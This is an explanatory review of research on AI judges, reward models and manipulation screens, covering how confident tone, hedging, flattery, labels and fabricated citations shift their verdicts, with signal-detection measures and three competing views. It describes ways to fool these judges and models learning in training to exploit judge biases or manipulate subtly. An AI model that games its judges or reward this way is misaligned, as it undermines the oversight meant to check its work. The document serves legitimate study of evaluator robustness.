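# AI judges swayed by confident, fluent and flattering responses

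## How AI judges work and what counts as a bias

An AI judge is a language model that scores, ranks or filters responses written by a person or another model. Developers use judges to compare chatbots, label training data for new models, and check a model's work before anyone relies on it. People could do all of this, but it would be slower and much more expensive. A manipulation screen is a judge with a narrower job, which is to flag or penalize manipulative responses. Manipulation here means influence on someone's beliefs, desires or emotions that serves a purpose other than informing them truthfully.

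Surface cues are features of a response, such as tone, length or a claimed endorsement, that can change while its content and correctness stay the same. Since 2023, a series of experiments has found that these cues change AI judges' verdicts. As a result, an ordinary judge gives some answers better marks than they deserve. The problem is more awkward for a judge used as a screen, because a manipulative writer would also use a confident manner, flattery and borrowed authority.

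### What a judge receives and returns

Every judge gets an instruction, a question, and one or two responses. Some also get a reference answer or a rubric (a written list of criteria). In pointwise judging, the judge scores one response alone, often from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it picks the better of two responses, usually with the option of a tie. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) writes a single trial as a random mapping from (q, r_A, r_B, p, θ) to a verdict or a score, where q is the question, r_A and r_B are the responses, p is the instruction template, and θ covers the rest of the set-up, such as which model judges and which response comes first. The mapping is random because the same input can produce a different verdict on the next run.

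Developers also build judges in different ways. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, distinguishes prompted judges (a general model given a suitable instruction), fine-tuned judges (a model with extra training for the job), and multi-agent judges (several models working together). It also covers reward models, which score each response independently and provide the reward in training pipelines.

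Much of the early case for AI judges rests on *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six models, and compared judges' votes with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. On first turns, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. They also found two biases. When they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. When they padded 23 answers by restating a list already in each answer, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time and GPT-4 9%. This was an early measurement of verbosity bias, a preference for the longer response when the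 added length adds no value. All three judges are long obsolete. The agreement figures also need careful interpretation, because judges can agree for bad reasons. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels on all seven of its graded-scale test sets.

The choice between pointwise and pairwise judging strongly affects how much surface cues sway a judge. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two MT-Bench answers each of four open-weight judges preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases in pairwise mode, while the order of the two scores changed in about 9% in pointwise mode. One weakness is that a language model did the rewriting, and on open-ended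 questions no automatic check can confirm that it didn't change the answers' quality.

Their other dataset avoids this problem because the judge's only criterion was whether a response followed formatting instructions, which a program can verify. When both responses followed every instruction, pointwise judges gave them identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases, while pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although they were allowed to. Apparently a judge comparing two equally good responses will usually find some reason to prefer one, and tone can be that reason. However, Zheng and colleagues pointed out that pointwise judging can miss small but real differences between two answers, because it scores them separately.

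### From a verdict to a training signal

Having a model judge by written principle goes back to Constitutional AI, a method that the AI company Anthropic developed to train a harmless assistant without human labels of harm. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote 16 short principles for comparing responses and had a language model apply them. One preference label takes this path:

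1. The assistant writes two responses to a prompt designed to draw out something harmful.
2. The judge receives the conversation, one principle picked at random, and the two responses as options A and B. The researchers read off the probability that the judge assigns to each letter and scale the two to sum to one. Those probabilities are the label, so a lukewarm verdict stays lukewarm.
3. A preference model trains on the labels. In this case 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness came from the judge and 135,296 about helpfulness came from people. The preference model learns to give any single response a score.
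4. The assistant trains by reinforcement learning, with that score as its reward.

By step 4 the judge is no longer used, but its habits persist in the preference model trained on its labels. In the standard form of a preference model, the logistic function converts the gap between two responses' scores into the predicted chance that one beats the other. A 50–50 label corresponds to no gap, and a 60–40 label to a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that whenever two responses are equally harmless but one is warmer, the judge favors the warmer one 60–40. The preference model then learns to add about 0.41 to the score for warmth, and reinforcement learning pushes the assistant toward warmth on every prompt where it can be warmer.

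Something like this may already have been visible in 2022. Several of the 16 principles used by Bai and colleagues call for the friendlier, more polite or more cordial response, and none mentions manipulation. The team found that assistants trained for too long could attach reassuring boilerplate to most of their answers to hostile prompts, an early sign of what optimizing against a judge can do. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, though the researchers judged this only by reading samples. They also found that a judge that reasons in writing before answering typically commits to one option, so its probabilities land near 0 or 1. Clamping those probabilities to between 40% and 60% led to better behavior.

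A manipulation screen could be used with this pipeline as a ranker, a filter or an evaluator. As a ranker, it supplies the labels in step 2 by applying a principle about manipulation. As a filter, it passes or rejects individual responses before they enter a training set or reach a user. As an evaluator, it is not used in training. It is applied to a sample of a finished model's responses, and the share it flags is used to measure that model.

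The same bias causes different problems depending on whether the judge is used as a ranker, a filter or an evaluator. A ranker compares two responses, so a cue that appears in both should roughly cancel out, but a cue that appears in only one can skew the comparison. A filter scores each response alone, so nothing cancels the bias, and its effect depends mainly on where the passing threshold is set. An evaluator can rate a model as less manipulative than its predecessor when only the model's tone has changed.

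### When a changed verdict is a bias

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, give the usual formal definition. Let x be the judge's input, meaning a question and an answer set into an instruction template, and let s(x) be the score. Let T be a rewrite that preserves the factual content and logical structure of the answer. An unbiased judge satisfies

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

where E is the average, which the definition needs because scores vary from run to run. A systematic difference between the two sides is a bias. For four of their seven cue types, Xu and colleagues left the answer itself untouched and added a line around it, such as a claim about who wrote it or what earlier reviewers thought. For the other three, a language model edited the text, inserting citations or changing its length or tone. Human raters checked the length and tone edits and found that the rated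 quality held.

A judge can satisfy the equation without being good at judging. For example, a judge that gives every response 5 out of 10 satisfies it. The equation also compares averages, so a judge could satisfy it even if a cue raises half its scores and lowers the other half.

Hedging, which is wording that marks uncertainty, such as "probably", can change what a claim means. "The drug works" and "the drug probably works" are different claims, and the hedged one is more accurate when the evidence is thin, so a judge that scores them differently may be judging correctly. Tone can carry information even when the content is the same. If confident writers are right more often than hesitant ones, a judge that can't check an answer will do better on average by giving some weight to confidence. A note that most earlier reviewers disliked an answer is also decent evidence, if it's true.

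So a violation of the equation shows that a judge is sensitive to a cue. Calling that sensitivity an error requires a further argument, such as that the cue is uninformative in the setting where the judge is used, or that whoever writes the responses can fake it without effort. The second argument is strong for language models, which can easily adopt a confident tone and, when a judge's score is their reward, are trained to do whatever raises it.

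Tripathi and colleagues define bias relative to the judge's instructions. They fix a criterion p, add a feature irrelevant to p, and count any change in the verdict as "distracted evaluation". This works well when p is adherence to formatting rules, because tone is then irrelevant by definition. It works less well for a manipulation screen, whose criterion covers how a response tries to influence its reader. Such a screen may well be right to flag a response more readily after someone adds flattery. Flagging a manipulative response less readily once it sounds like an expert is more worrying and much harder to defend.

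### Measuring how far a cue moves a judge

For pointwise judges, the simplest measure is the score shift, the average of s(T(x)) minus s(x). Xu and colleagues tested seven judges on a ten-point scale. Cues that made a response look worse lowered scores by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Cues that made it look better raised scores by 0.02 to 0.24 points on average, excluding two kinds of favorable cue that tended to lower scores.

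The verdict flip rate is the share of verdicts that change after a rewrite. It needs a baseline, because verdicts also change when nothing is rewritten. Yagubyan ran two small OpenAI judges 50 times on each of 29 closely matched pairs, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same pair. The order of the responses varied between runs, so position bias probably explains some of this. Tripathi and colleagues read the judge's probabilities directly and combined both orders, which should remove most of this noise from their 35%. If a study samples only one verdict before a rewrite and one after, its flip rate still includes the noise.

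Many screens return only yes or no, and for these a single accuracy figure mixes up two things. One is discriminability, written d′: how well the judge separates bad responses from good ones, wherever it sets its bar. The other is the decision criterion, written c: where the bar is. Both come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human perception. Let H be the share of bad responses that get a "yes" and F the share of good responses that get one, with "yes" meaning "flag as manipulative". Then

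d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve (z of 0.5 is 0, and z of 0.84 is about 1). A higher c means more reluctance to flag. A related measure is AUROC, the probability that the judge scores a random bad response as worse than a random good one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

In a hypothetical example, a screen flags 80% of manipulative responses and 10% of honest ones. Someone then rewrites all the responses in a confident expert tone. In the last row of the table, only the manipulative responses are rewritten.

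| Wording | Manipulative flagged | Honest flagged | d′ | c | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Expert tone for all | 60% | 4% | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Expert tone for manipulative only | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 0.86 |

(The AUROC values assume that the judge's impressions of good and bad responses follow normal curves of equal spread.)

When all the responses change tone, the screen misses twice as many manipulative ones, mainly because its threshold for flagging has risen, while d′ hardly changes. An operator who noticed could lower the threshold until the screen again flagged 10% of honest responses, and it would then catch about 76% of the manipulative ones.

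This kind of error can be hard to notice because overall accuracy can improve as it gets worse. Suppose 100 responses in every 1,000 are manipulative. Before the rewrite, the screen judges 890 of the 1,000 correctly. Afterwards it judges 924 correctly, because it wrongly flags fewer honest responses, but the number of manipulative responses it misses rises from 20 to 40. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in real judges in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. Plausible explanations made the judges more willing to accept on average, without a clear change in average d′.

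Judges can also become stricter. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five judges accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which came with a detailed account of how the recommender had supposedly checked its work. The judges always had the evidence that disproved the planted errors, and they still caught nearly all of them, but some judges rejected more correct recommendations when the accounts were longer. The most susceptible judge rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no account attached and 96% with the most elaborate one. A negative c means severity in this study, which counts rejection as "yes", but leniency in Cai and colleagues' study, which counts acceptance as "yes".

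The formula for d′ also assumes equal spread, which may well be wrong. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this assumption on three small models that were answering factual questions, not acting as judges. The test plots z(H) against z(F) as the bar moves. Equal spread gives a line with a slope of 1, but the models' slopes were between 0.52 and 0.84. If the invented screen had a slope of 0.6, raising the bar until it flagged only 4% of honest responses would still leave it catching 71% of manipulative ones. A catch rate of 60% would then mean that the expert tone had reduced the screen's discriminability, not just raised its bar. One pair of rates before the rewrite and one after aren't enough to tell which happened, which is a reason to prefer studies that collect graded scores.

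In the last row of the table, only manipulative responses take on the expert tone. This is the worst case for a screen, and probably the most realistic one where an author has something to gain. The screen's d′ falls to 1.53, and changing the threshold can't restore its lost ability to distinguish manipulative responses from others.

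## Three views on whether a swayable judge can screen for manipulation

That screen was invented, and people who agree that surface cues sway judges can still disagree about how closely real screens resemble it. The most pessimistic view is that a judge is vulnerable to the same manipulation it is supposed to detect. Skeptics reply that the effect is small, is an artifact of test design, or reflects reasonable inference from limited information. Others hold that the bias is real but that comparison, procedure and measurement can limit it. Few papers defend any of these positions outright, and some provide evidence for more than one.

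### The shared-weakness view

This argument starts with how developers train the model that writes a response and the model that judges it. Both learn from similar text and are then tuned toward what people prefer. People tend to like confident, warm and agreeable answers, so this tuning probably leads the writer to produce such answers and the judge to reward them.

The best evidence of overlap between models concerns factual mistakes, not tone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. A judge that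 would have made the same mistake marks the wrong answer as correct, so the judges in the study overstated the accuracy of weaker models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, where nine judges marked answers from 39 models. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. Neither study shows that models with shared mistakes also share a weakness for flattery. Still, if models from different companies converge on the same wrong answers, it would be a little surprising if they differed completely in what sways them.

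The argument also depends on a distinction between recognizing a tactic and resisting it. A judge recognizes flattery if it labels flattery correctly when asked, and resists it if its verdict would be the same without it. A judge could label flattery perfectly and still give flattering answers extra marks, much as someone can know how an advertisement works and buy the product anyway.

Several results suggest that a judge can have one of the two abilities without the other. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) told a judge grading mathematics to ignore attempts at persuasion. The instruction only partly helped, and asking the judge to reason step by step tended to make the bias worse. Knowing the facts may not be enough either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two runs of a judge that could inspect a database for itself. In both runs, the judge confirmed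 that all 200 rows had migrated correctly. But in the run where it had also seen a false assessment from a supposed expert, it failed the migration and scored it 0.70, compared with 0.99 in the other run. This is a single illustrative case, but the judge had already done the check that should have settled the matter.

A judge that gives consistent verdicts can still be swayed. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) reports that judges gave stable verdicts when asked the same thing repeatedly, but reversed them when someone challenged them in conversation, especially by invoking authority.

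One might reply that the distinction between recognizing manipulation and reaching a verdict doesn't apply to a manipulation screen, because recognizing manipulation is the verdict. That seems right for tactics the screen treats as manipulative, but not for other cues. An expert tone, for example, can make a misleading claim read like plain information, so even a judge that catches every crude compliment could rate the response as less manipulative than it otherwise would.

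The shared-weakness view is most pessimistic about training. As with warmth in the earlier example, a model in training can pick up any cue that reliably raises its score, even without understanding its judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that models may learn to exploit a judge's biases instead of writing better responses. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further, calling both humans and AI systems that give feedback "generally exploitable". In the paper's experiments, using a judge to filter the training data often reduced harmful behavior but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

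Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can only learn tactics that work on annotators in general. This protection mostly disappears if a developer uses one fixed judge for a whole training run, because a tactic that works on that judge keeps working.

### The skeptical view

Skeptics can point out that the measured effects are small. In the mathematics experiments by Hwang and colleagues, each persuasive tactic raised scores by an average of about 1% to 4%, counting only the cases where scores rose. GPT-4o gave flattering solutions lower marks on five of six test sets. A judge with an error of this size could still separate very bad responses from good ones.

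They can also point to biases that shrank when tested properly. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own answers, is the clearest case. Earlier studies measured how often a judge voted for its own answer when that answer was worse. But Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a question a model answered badly is probably hard for it, so it may also struggle to tell which of two answers is better. If it does, some of its votes for itself will be guesses.

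Their control replaces the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and measures how often the judge votes for the replacement. On one set of open-ended questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers 37.6% of its vote, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. But some of the bias was real, since Gemma-2-9B still favored its own inferior answers by 22.9 points on the same questions.

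Tests of hedging have had a similar problem. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) found a large penalty for hedged answers in a pilot, but it disappeared when they fixed unnatural wording in the test items. Confident wording then made little difference except in ties. However, they gave their judge the correct answer, which many judges don't have.

Better controls don't always support the skeptics. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then had the same models judge the selections. The selections contained no prose, so writing style couldn't affect the scores. Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average, but the researchers found no overall self-preference after accounting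 for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. They then told the judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was their own or another model's. All ten gave higher scores under the "own" label, by about 0.4 points on average on a seven-point scale, regardless of which model had made the selection. The judges were therefore biased by a surface cue, the label, even in a study whose controls had ruled out an overall self-preference.

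A more ambitious defense is that using such cues is often reasonable. Suppose (again the numbers are invented) that 60% of correct answers and 30% of wrong answers sound confident, and that half of all answers are correct. By Bayes' rule,

P(correct | confident) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67

A judge with no way to check the answers should use confidence as a cue. If it accepts confident answers and rejects the rest, it will be right 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. But suppose all authors learn to sound confident in every answer, whether or not they are correct. The probability that a confident answer is correct then falls back to 50%, and a judge that still accepts confident answers will accept every wrong one, up from 30%.

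The example also implies a limit on how far confidence should move a judge that *can* check an answer. In the example, a confident tone is twice as common among correct answers as among wrong ones, so it doubles the odds that an answer is correct. If the judge's own check leaves a 5% chance that the answer is correct, a confident tone should raise that to about 10%, which is still much too low to accept it. The tone should tip a judge into accepting only if the judge already put the chance above one in three. This limit is hard to reconcile with the finding by Cai and colleagues that persuasive explanations caused errors even on easy questions that the judges could answer correctly on their own. An explanation carries more information than tone, but a judge that can work out the answer shouldn't need to rely on the explanation.

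The skeptics also have an argument specific to manipulation screens. A judge may give a response some credit for flattery when asked whether it is good, but treat the same flattery as evidence of manipulation when asked whether it is manipulative. A manipulative writer would then do better without it. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) offers some support. Telling models to look for unsupported or purely rhetorical claims in another model's arguments made them clearly less likely to be swayed. Those models were taking part in a debate-like exchange, not screening responses, so the result may not transfer. Such an instruction also seems more likely to help with flattery than with a calm, expert manner, which doesn't look like a tactic.

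### The containment view

On the containment view, AI judges are flawed but can still be useful if their operators know the flaws well enough to work around them.

One approach is to give the judge a more honest answer to the same question, to compare with the response. Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), in *But what is your honest answer?*, point out that fact-checking won't expose manipulation in a response that is accurate in every detail. The comparison might, because it lets the judge see what the response left out or exaggerated. When the researchers supplied more honest answers, capable judges detected manipulation better, but the weakest judge did worse.

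Eshuijs and colleagues use the alternative only as a reference point and count only the original response's score. Their setup therefore differs from that of the pairwise judges, which Tripathi and colleagues found easier to sway.

Some cues, such as the label effect that Chae and colleagues measured, can be removed by not telling the judge who wrote the response. Tone is harder to remove because it is part of the text the judge has to read. A common suggestion is to use a panel of judges, which helps more when the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges misses 20% of manipulative responses. If their misses are independent, a majority vote misses about 10%. If all three miss the same responses, the vote still misses 20%.

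The evidence of shared errors from Kim and colleagues is therefore a serious objection to relying on panels. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) states that panels and order swaps reduce variation among judges but not the biases they share. It also reports one such bias, in which AI judges' ratings of a model's behavior tended to match how the model described itself, while human ratings of the same behavior did not.

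The third view is that evaluators should measure a judge's biases and correct for them. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of the four judges it studied preferred longer responses and one did not, and it recommends checking which biases a judge has before choosing it. Kim and colleagues advise calibrating each pairing of judge and judged model against known correct answers. Goel and colleagues want evaluators to report how similar the two models are and correct for that similarity.

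This is good advice where correct answers exist, but it is much less clear what to calibrate against when judging manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested a screen that looks for eight manipulative cues. The screen reached 94.8% accuracy on one set of labeled responses, but matched human raters only 57.3% of the time on a harder set stocked with responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. It agreed more with experts, so the raters may account for some of the mismatch. The three people who ranked each group of responses for Eshuijs and colleagues also agreed only weakly about which were more manipulative, although their majority votes mostly went in the expected direction. Under these conditions, an operator can probably measure a screen's average performance, but will find it harder to tell which individual verdicts are wrong.

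### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether a cue such as confident wording can outweigh correctness. If it only breaks ties, a judge that can check answers will rarely pass a wrong one because of its tone. This is less reassuring when the judge supplies training labels, because two responses from the same model are often nearly tied.

The views also differ on whether the bias persists when the judge is told to look for manipulation. Skeptics would expect that instruction to weaken or reverse the bias. On the shared-weakness view, the instruction will work for obvious tactics but fail for cues that resemble good writing. A test to distinguish these views has to vary the cue while holding the manipulative content fixed.

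Training could amplify the bias beyond the small effects that skeptics cite, most of which are averages over cues that researchers wrote in advance. Training can search for the wording that sways a particular judge most, and that wording could raise the score much more than the average cue does. But if honest improvement is an easier way to raise the score, the bias might stay small.

The containment view depends most on whether remedies last. If an operator calibrated a judge when confident answers were correct 67% of the time, the calibration would be wrong once every author had learned to sound confident. The faster authors adapt, the more often the operator must recalibrate, and the harder it is to keep pace with a model in training.

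## Whether confident wording outweighs correctness

Researchers can test whether confident wording outweighs correctness by hedging a right answer, leaving a wrong one unhedged, and seeing which the judge prefers. The wrong answer almost never wins in some tests and wins most of the time in others. Much of the difference seems to come from how easily the judge can tell which answer is right.

### The first measurements

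Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, were apparently the first to measure how hedging affects a judge's verdict. Their benchmark, EMBER, adds phrases such as "I am confident" or "I'm not sure" to existing answers. They took the 20 confidence markers and the 20 hedges that language models use most, had GPT-4o insert them in proportion to how often models use them, and checked the results by hand.

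In the pointwise half of EMBER, a judge sees a question, a reference answer and one response, and decides whether the response is correct. GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote the 2,000 responses. As a judge, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain, 91.2% with a confidence marker and 73.7% with a hedge. Hedging lowered the acceptance rate of Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, from 95.0% to 47.8%, but lowered that of the larger Llama-3-70B by only 3 points. The paper describes GPT-4-turbo as an exception that favors answers with markers, but this appears to be a mistake in its main table, because the separate results for the two question sets show that GPT-4-turbo's acceptance rate for correct answers also fell by about 3 points when they were hedged.

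Hedges also made judges reject more wrong answers. GPT-4o correctly rejected 82.1% of GPT-4's wrong answers in plain form and 88.6% in hedged form. Hedging made GPT-4o more reluctant to accept any answer, as its decision criterion c rose from about −0.27 to 0.29 (counting acceptance as "yes"). Hedging probably also made it worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, since its d′ fell from about 2.4 to 1.8, but the d′ estimate is uncertain because it depends on only 156 wrong answers and on the equal-spread assumption.

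The pairwise half has 823 instructions, each with one right and one wrong response, and no reference answer. The judges saw each pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of cases in which they chose the right response.

| Judge | Both plain | Right hedged, wrong plain | Right hedged, wrong with confidence marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 46.8 | 52.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3 | 58.0 | 63.4 |
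| Llama-3-70B | 88.5 | 72.0 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9 | 86.3 | 88.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 88.3 | 90.3 |

When the correct response was hedged, Llama-3-8B chose the incorrect response more often than the correct one. The stronger judges usually still chose the correct response, but GPT-4o's error rate rose from 6.7% to 11.7%.

All five judges were swayed more by a plain wrong answer than by one with a confidence marker. So avoiding hedges helped a response, but announcing confidence did not. The distinction matters when comparing studies, because some researchers use "assertive" for a plain statement and others for a statement with words like "definitely" added.

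Part of the penalty for hedging may be reasonable. About a fifth of the hedges that Lee and colleagues inserted were "seems unlikely", "I don't know" or "I cannot provide a definitive answer". These can reverse an answer or turn it into a refusal, so a judge that marks them down isn't clearly making a mistake.

The same phrases hardly affected people, however. Nine annotators, three for each version, marked 100 answers against a reference. Their accuracy was 87.3% on both plain answers and answers with confidence markers, and 87.0% on hedged ones. The sample was small, and the annotators didn't do the pairwise task, where hedging might have affected them more.

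### A large penalty that disappeared

Datta and Baitalik tried to extend this finding to other languages, but their result was narrower. They wrote 320 short factual questions, each with a reference answer and a wrong alternative, and put them into English, Hindi, Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English) and Bengali. Each answer had an assertive version, which stated it directly, and a hedged version, which began with something like "I think" or "probably". GPT-4o-mini judged all 5,120 items (320 questions × 4 languages × 2 answers × 2 wordings) and was given the reference answer each time.

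Their pilot had 80 items from five questions. The judge accepted 95% of the correct assertive answers and 60% of the correct hedged ones. If the pilot had the same balanced design as the full benchmark, this apparently severe penalty for hedging is the difference between 19 and 12 answers out of 20. The researchers reviewed the errors and found that some Hindi templates were unnatural or ambiguous, so the judge could plausibly have misread them.

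With rewritten templates and added quality checks, the judge accepted 99.84% of correct assertive answers and 99.92% of correct hedged ones. It made ten errors across all 5,120 items, and none seems related to hedging. Seven came from a question whose correct answer was the Moon and whose "wrong" answer was Luna, another name for the Moon.

The benchmark also grew from five questions to 320 between the two runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new templates. It does show that a few badly worded items can produce what looks like a real bias. EMBER is less likely to have this problem because its answers are in English and were edited for naturalness, but its more awkward hedges may still cause it.

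In the pairwise test, GPT-4o-mini had to choose the more correct of two answers or declare a tie:

| Pair (1,280 of each) | Assertive wins | Hedged wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, assertive wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

Datta and Baitalik conclude that assertiveness works as a tie-breaker, because the judge almost always preferred the assertive answer when both answers were correct, but almost never when the assertive one was wrong.

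The results for two wrong answers complicate this a little. A judge that generally favored assertive wording should favor it there too, but this one declared a tie 89% of the time. One possible explanation is that a correct assertive answer looks most like the reference, which is also short and plain. Datta and Baitalik raise this possibility and don't claim to have found a general bias against hedging. Alternatively, the judge may have treated two wrong answers as equally bad without considering their wording.

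### Why a tie-breaker can leave the facts alone

A simple model can account for both the 1,276 wins and the 2. Suppose the judge's impression is that the hedged answer is better on the facts by an amount g, and that the assertive answer gets a bonus b for its tone. Suppose also that the comparison is subject to random noise with spread σ. Then

P(judge picks the assertive answer) = Φ((b − g)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, the reverse of the z used earlier. When both answers are correct, g is zero. Even a small bonus then wins nearly every time, as long as the noise is smaller still. When the assertive answer is wrong and the judge can see that, g is large and the bonus makes no difference.

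If a tie counts as half a win for each side, the results imply that b is about 3σ and g about 6σ, so being right counted for roughly twice as much as sounding sure. These estimates are rough because they depend on a handful of exceptional cases and treat all questions as equally easy. But they suggest that the judge resisted assertive wrong answers because the reference made g large, not because the bonus for tone was negligible. If a harder question or a missing reference reduced g below 3σ and the bonus stayed the same, the assertive wrong answer would usually win.

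EMBER offers some support for this account. Lee and colleagues had Llama-3-70B compare answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model, where both answers, one or neither might be correct. The judge preferred the stronger model's answers 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added hedging to those answers, the figure fell to 22.8%, a drop of about 36 points. For the same judge, the drop was only 16.5 points when exactly one answer in each pair was correct. Many of the pairs in the first comparison were presumably close to ties, so the bonus for confident wording could more easily decide the outcome.

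Ties are also common when a judge labels training data. Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly 90% of the time, and a developer samples two independent answers to each question. Both will be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so correctness can't separate the answers in 82% of pairs. If one answer in such a pair hedges and the other doesn't, a judge like GPT-4o-mini will usually choose between them based on tone.

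Preferring the assertive answer may not be an error when both answers are right. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Bias After Another* that a scorer competent at a task should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. By that standard, all 1,276 assertive wins between correct answers were justified. The 116 between wrong answers were not, but they are a small share of the total.

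A preference model trained on such labels may learn a general rule that hedging lowers scores, as with warmth in the earlier example. A model trained on those scores could then score higher by dropping hedges, even from answers there is good reason to doubt.

### Judges without a reference answer

Datta and Baitalik tested one judge, GPT-4o-mini, with one prompt that included a reference answer. This made judging easier, because GPT-4o-mini could score almost perfectly by matching short strings. Their results therefore can't show how a judge behaves when it has to work out the answer itself.

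In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, apparently without giving the judge a reference. They took 500 pairs of answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and had a language model rewrite each wrong answer in definitive terms and each correct answer in uncertain ones. Under an ordinary judging prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%.

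These results support the skeptics. The researchers didn't report how the judges did on plain versions of the same pairs, so some of the errors may come from gaps in the judges' knowledge rather than from tone. But TruthfulQA has been public for years, and its answers may have been in the judges' training data, which would help them almost as much as having a reference answer.

Fabricated authority lowered accuracy much more. When Yin and colleagues instead added invented citations and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers, accuracy fell to 78.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 71.2% for gpt-oss-120b and 51.0% for Gemma 4. The questions came from the same source, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the gap. In the model above, a confident tone only adds to b. An invented study also looks like evidence, so it can reduce g by lowering the judge's confidence in its own knowledge.

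The benchmark in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* counts only pairs that a judge had ranked correctly before the rewrite, which helps separate bias from ignorance of the right answer. It includes a test of assertiveness and starts from pairs that people had ranked by preference, so it is closer to everyday use than trivia questions are. Judges differed substantially in their susceptibility to its 12 kinds of bias, which is another reason not to generalize from GPT-4o-mini.

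The biggest gap in the evidence is still long answers to contested questions. Lee and colleagues, Datta and Baitalik, and Yin and colleagues all used pairs in which one or both answers were clearly right. When informed people disagree about the answer, g may be close to zero for every pair, and the tie-breaker could then decide a large share of verdicts. The open-ended MT-Bench comparisons by Tripathi and colleagues offer some support for this, but their headline flip rate combines the effects of assertiveness, length and flattery. A manipulation screen would often have to judge such answers, since a misleading argument about policy or medicine seldom has an agreed reference answer.

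### Reward models and stated confidence

Reward models, which score answers without a reference answer or written reasoning, show the strongest preference for unhedged answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that one reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with a confidence marker 0.82 and hedged statements −1.86. Lee and colleagues later found the same order in most judges.

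Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested the effect of stated confidence separately from the wording of the answer. They told reward models that each response would come with a confidence score from 0 to 10, then added a random high score (7 to 10) to one copy of a response and a random low score (0 to 3) to another. The models consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, even when people had rejected the response. When the researchers gave the better of two different responses a low score and the worse one a high score, the models chose the worse response much more often than they did without scores. The researchers also found that chatbots mostly reported confidence near the top of the scale after training with human feedback, but used more of the range before it.

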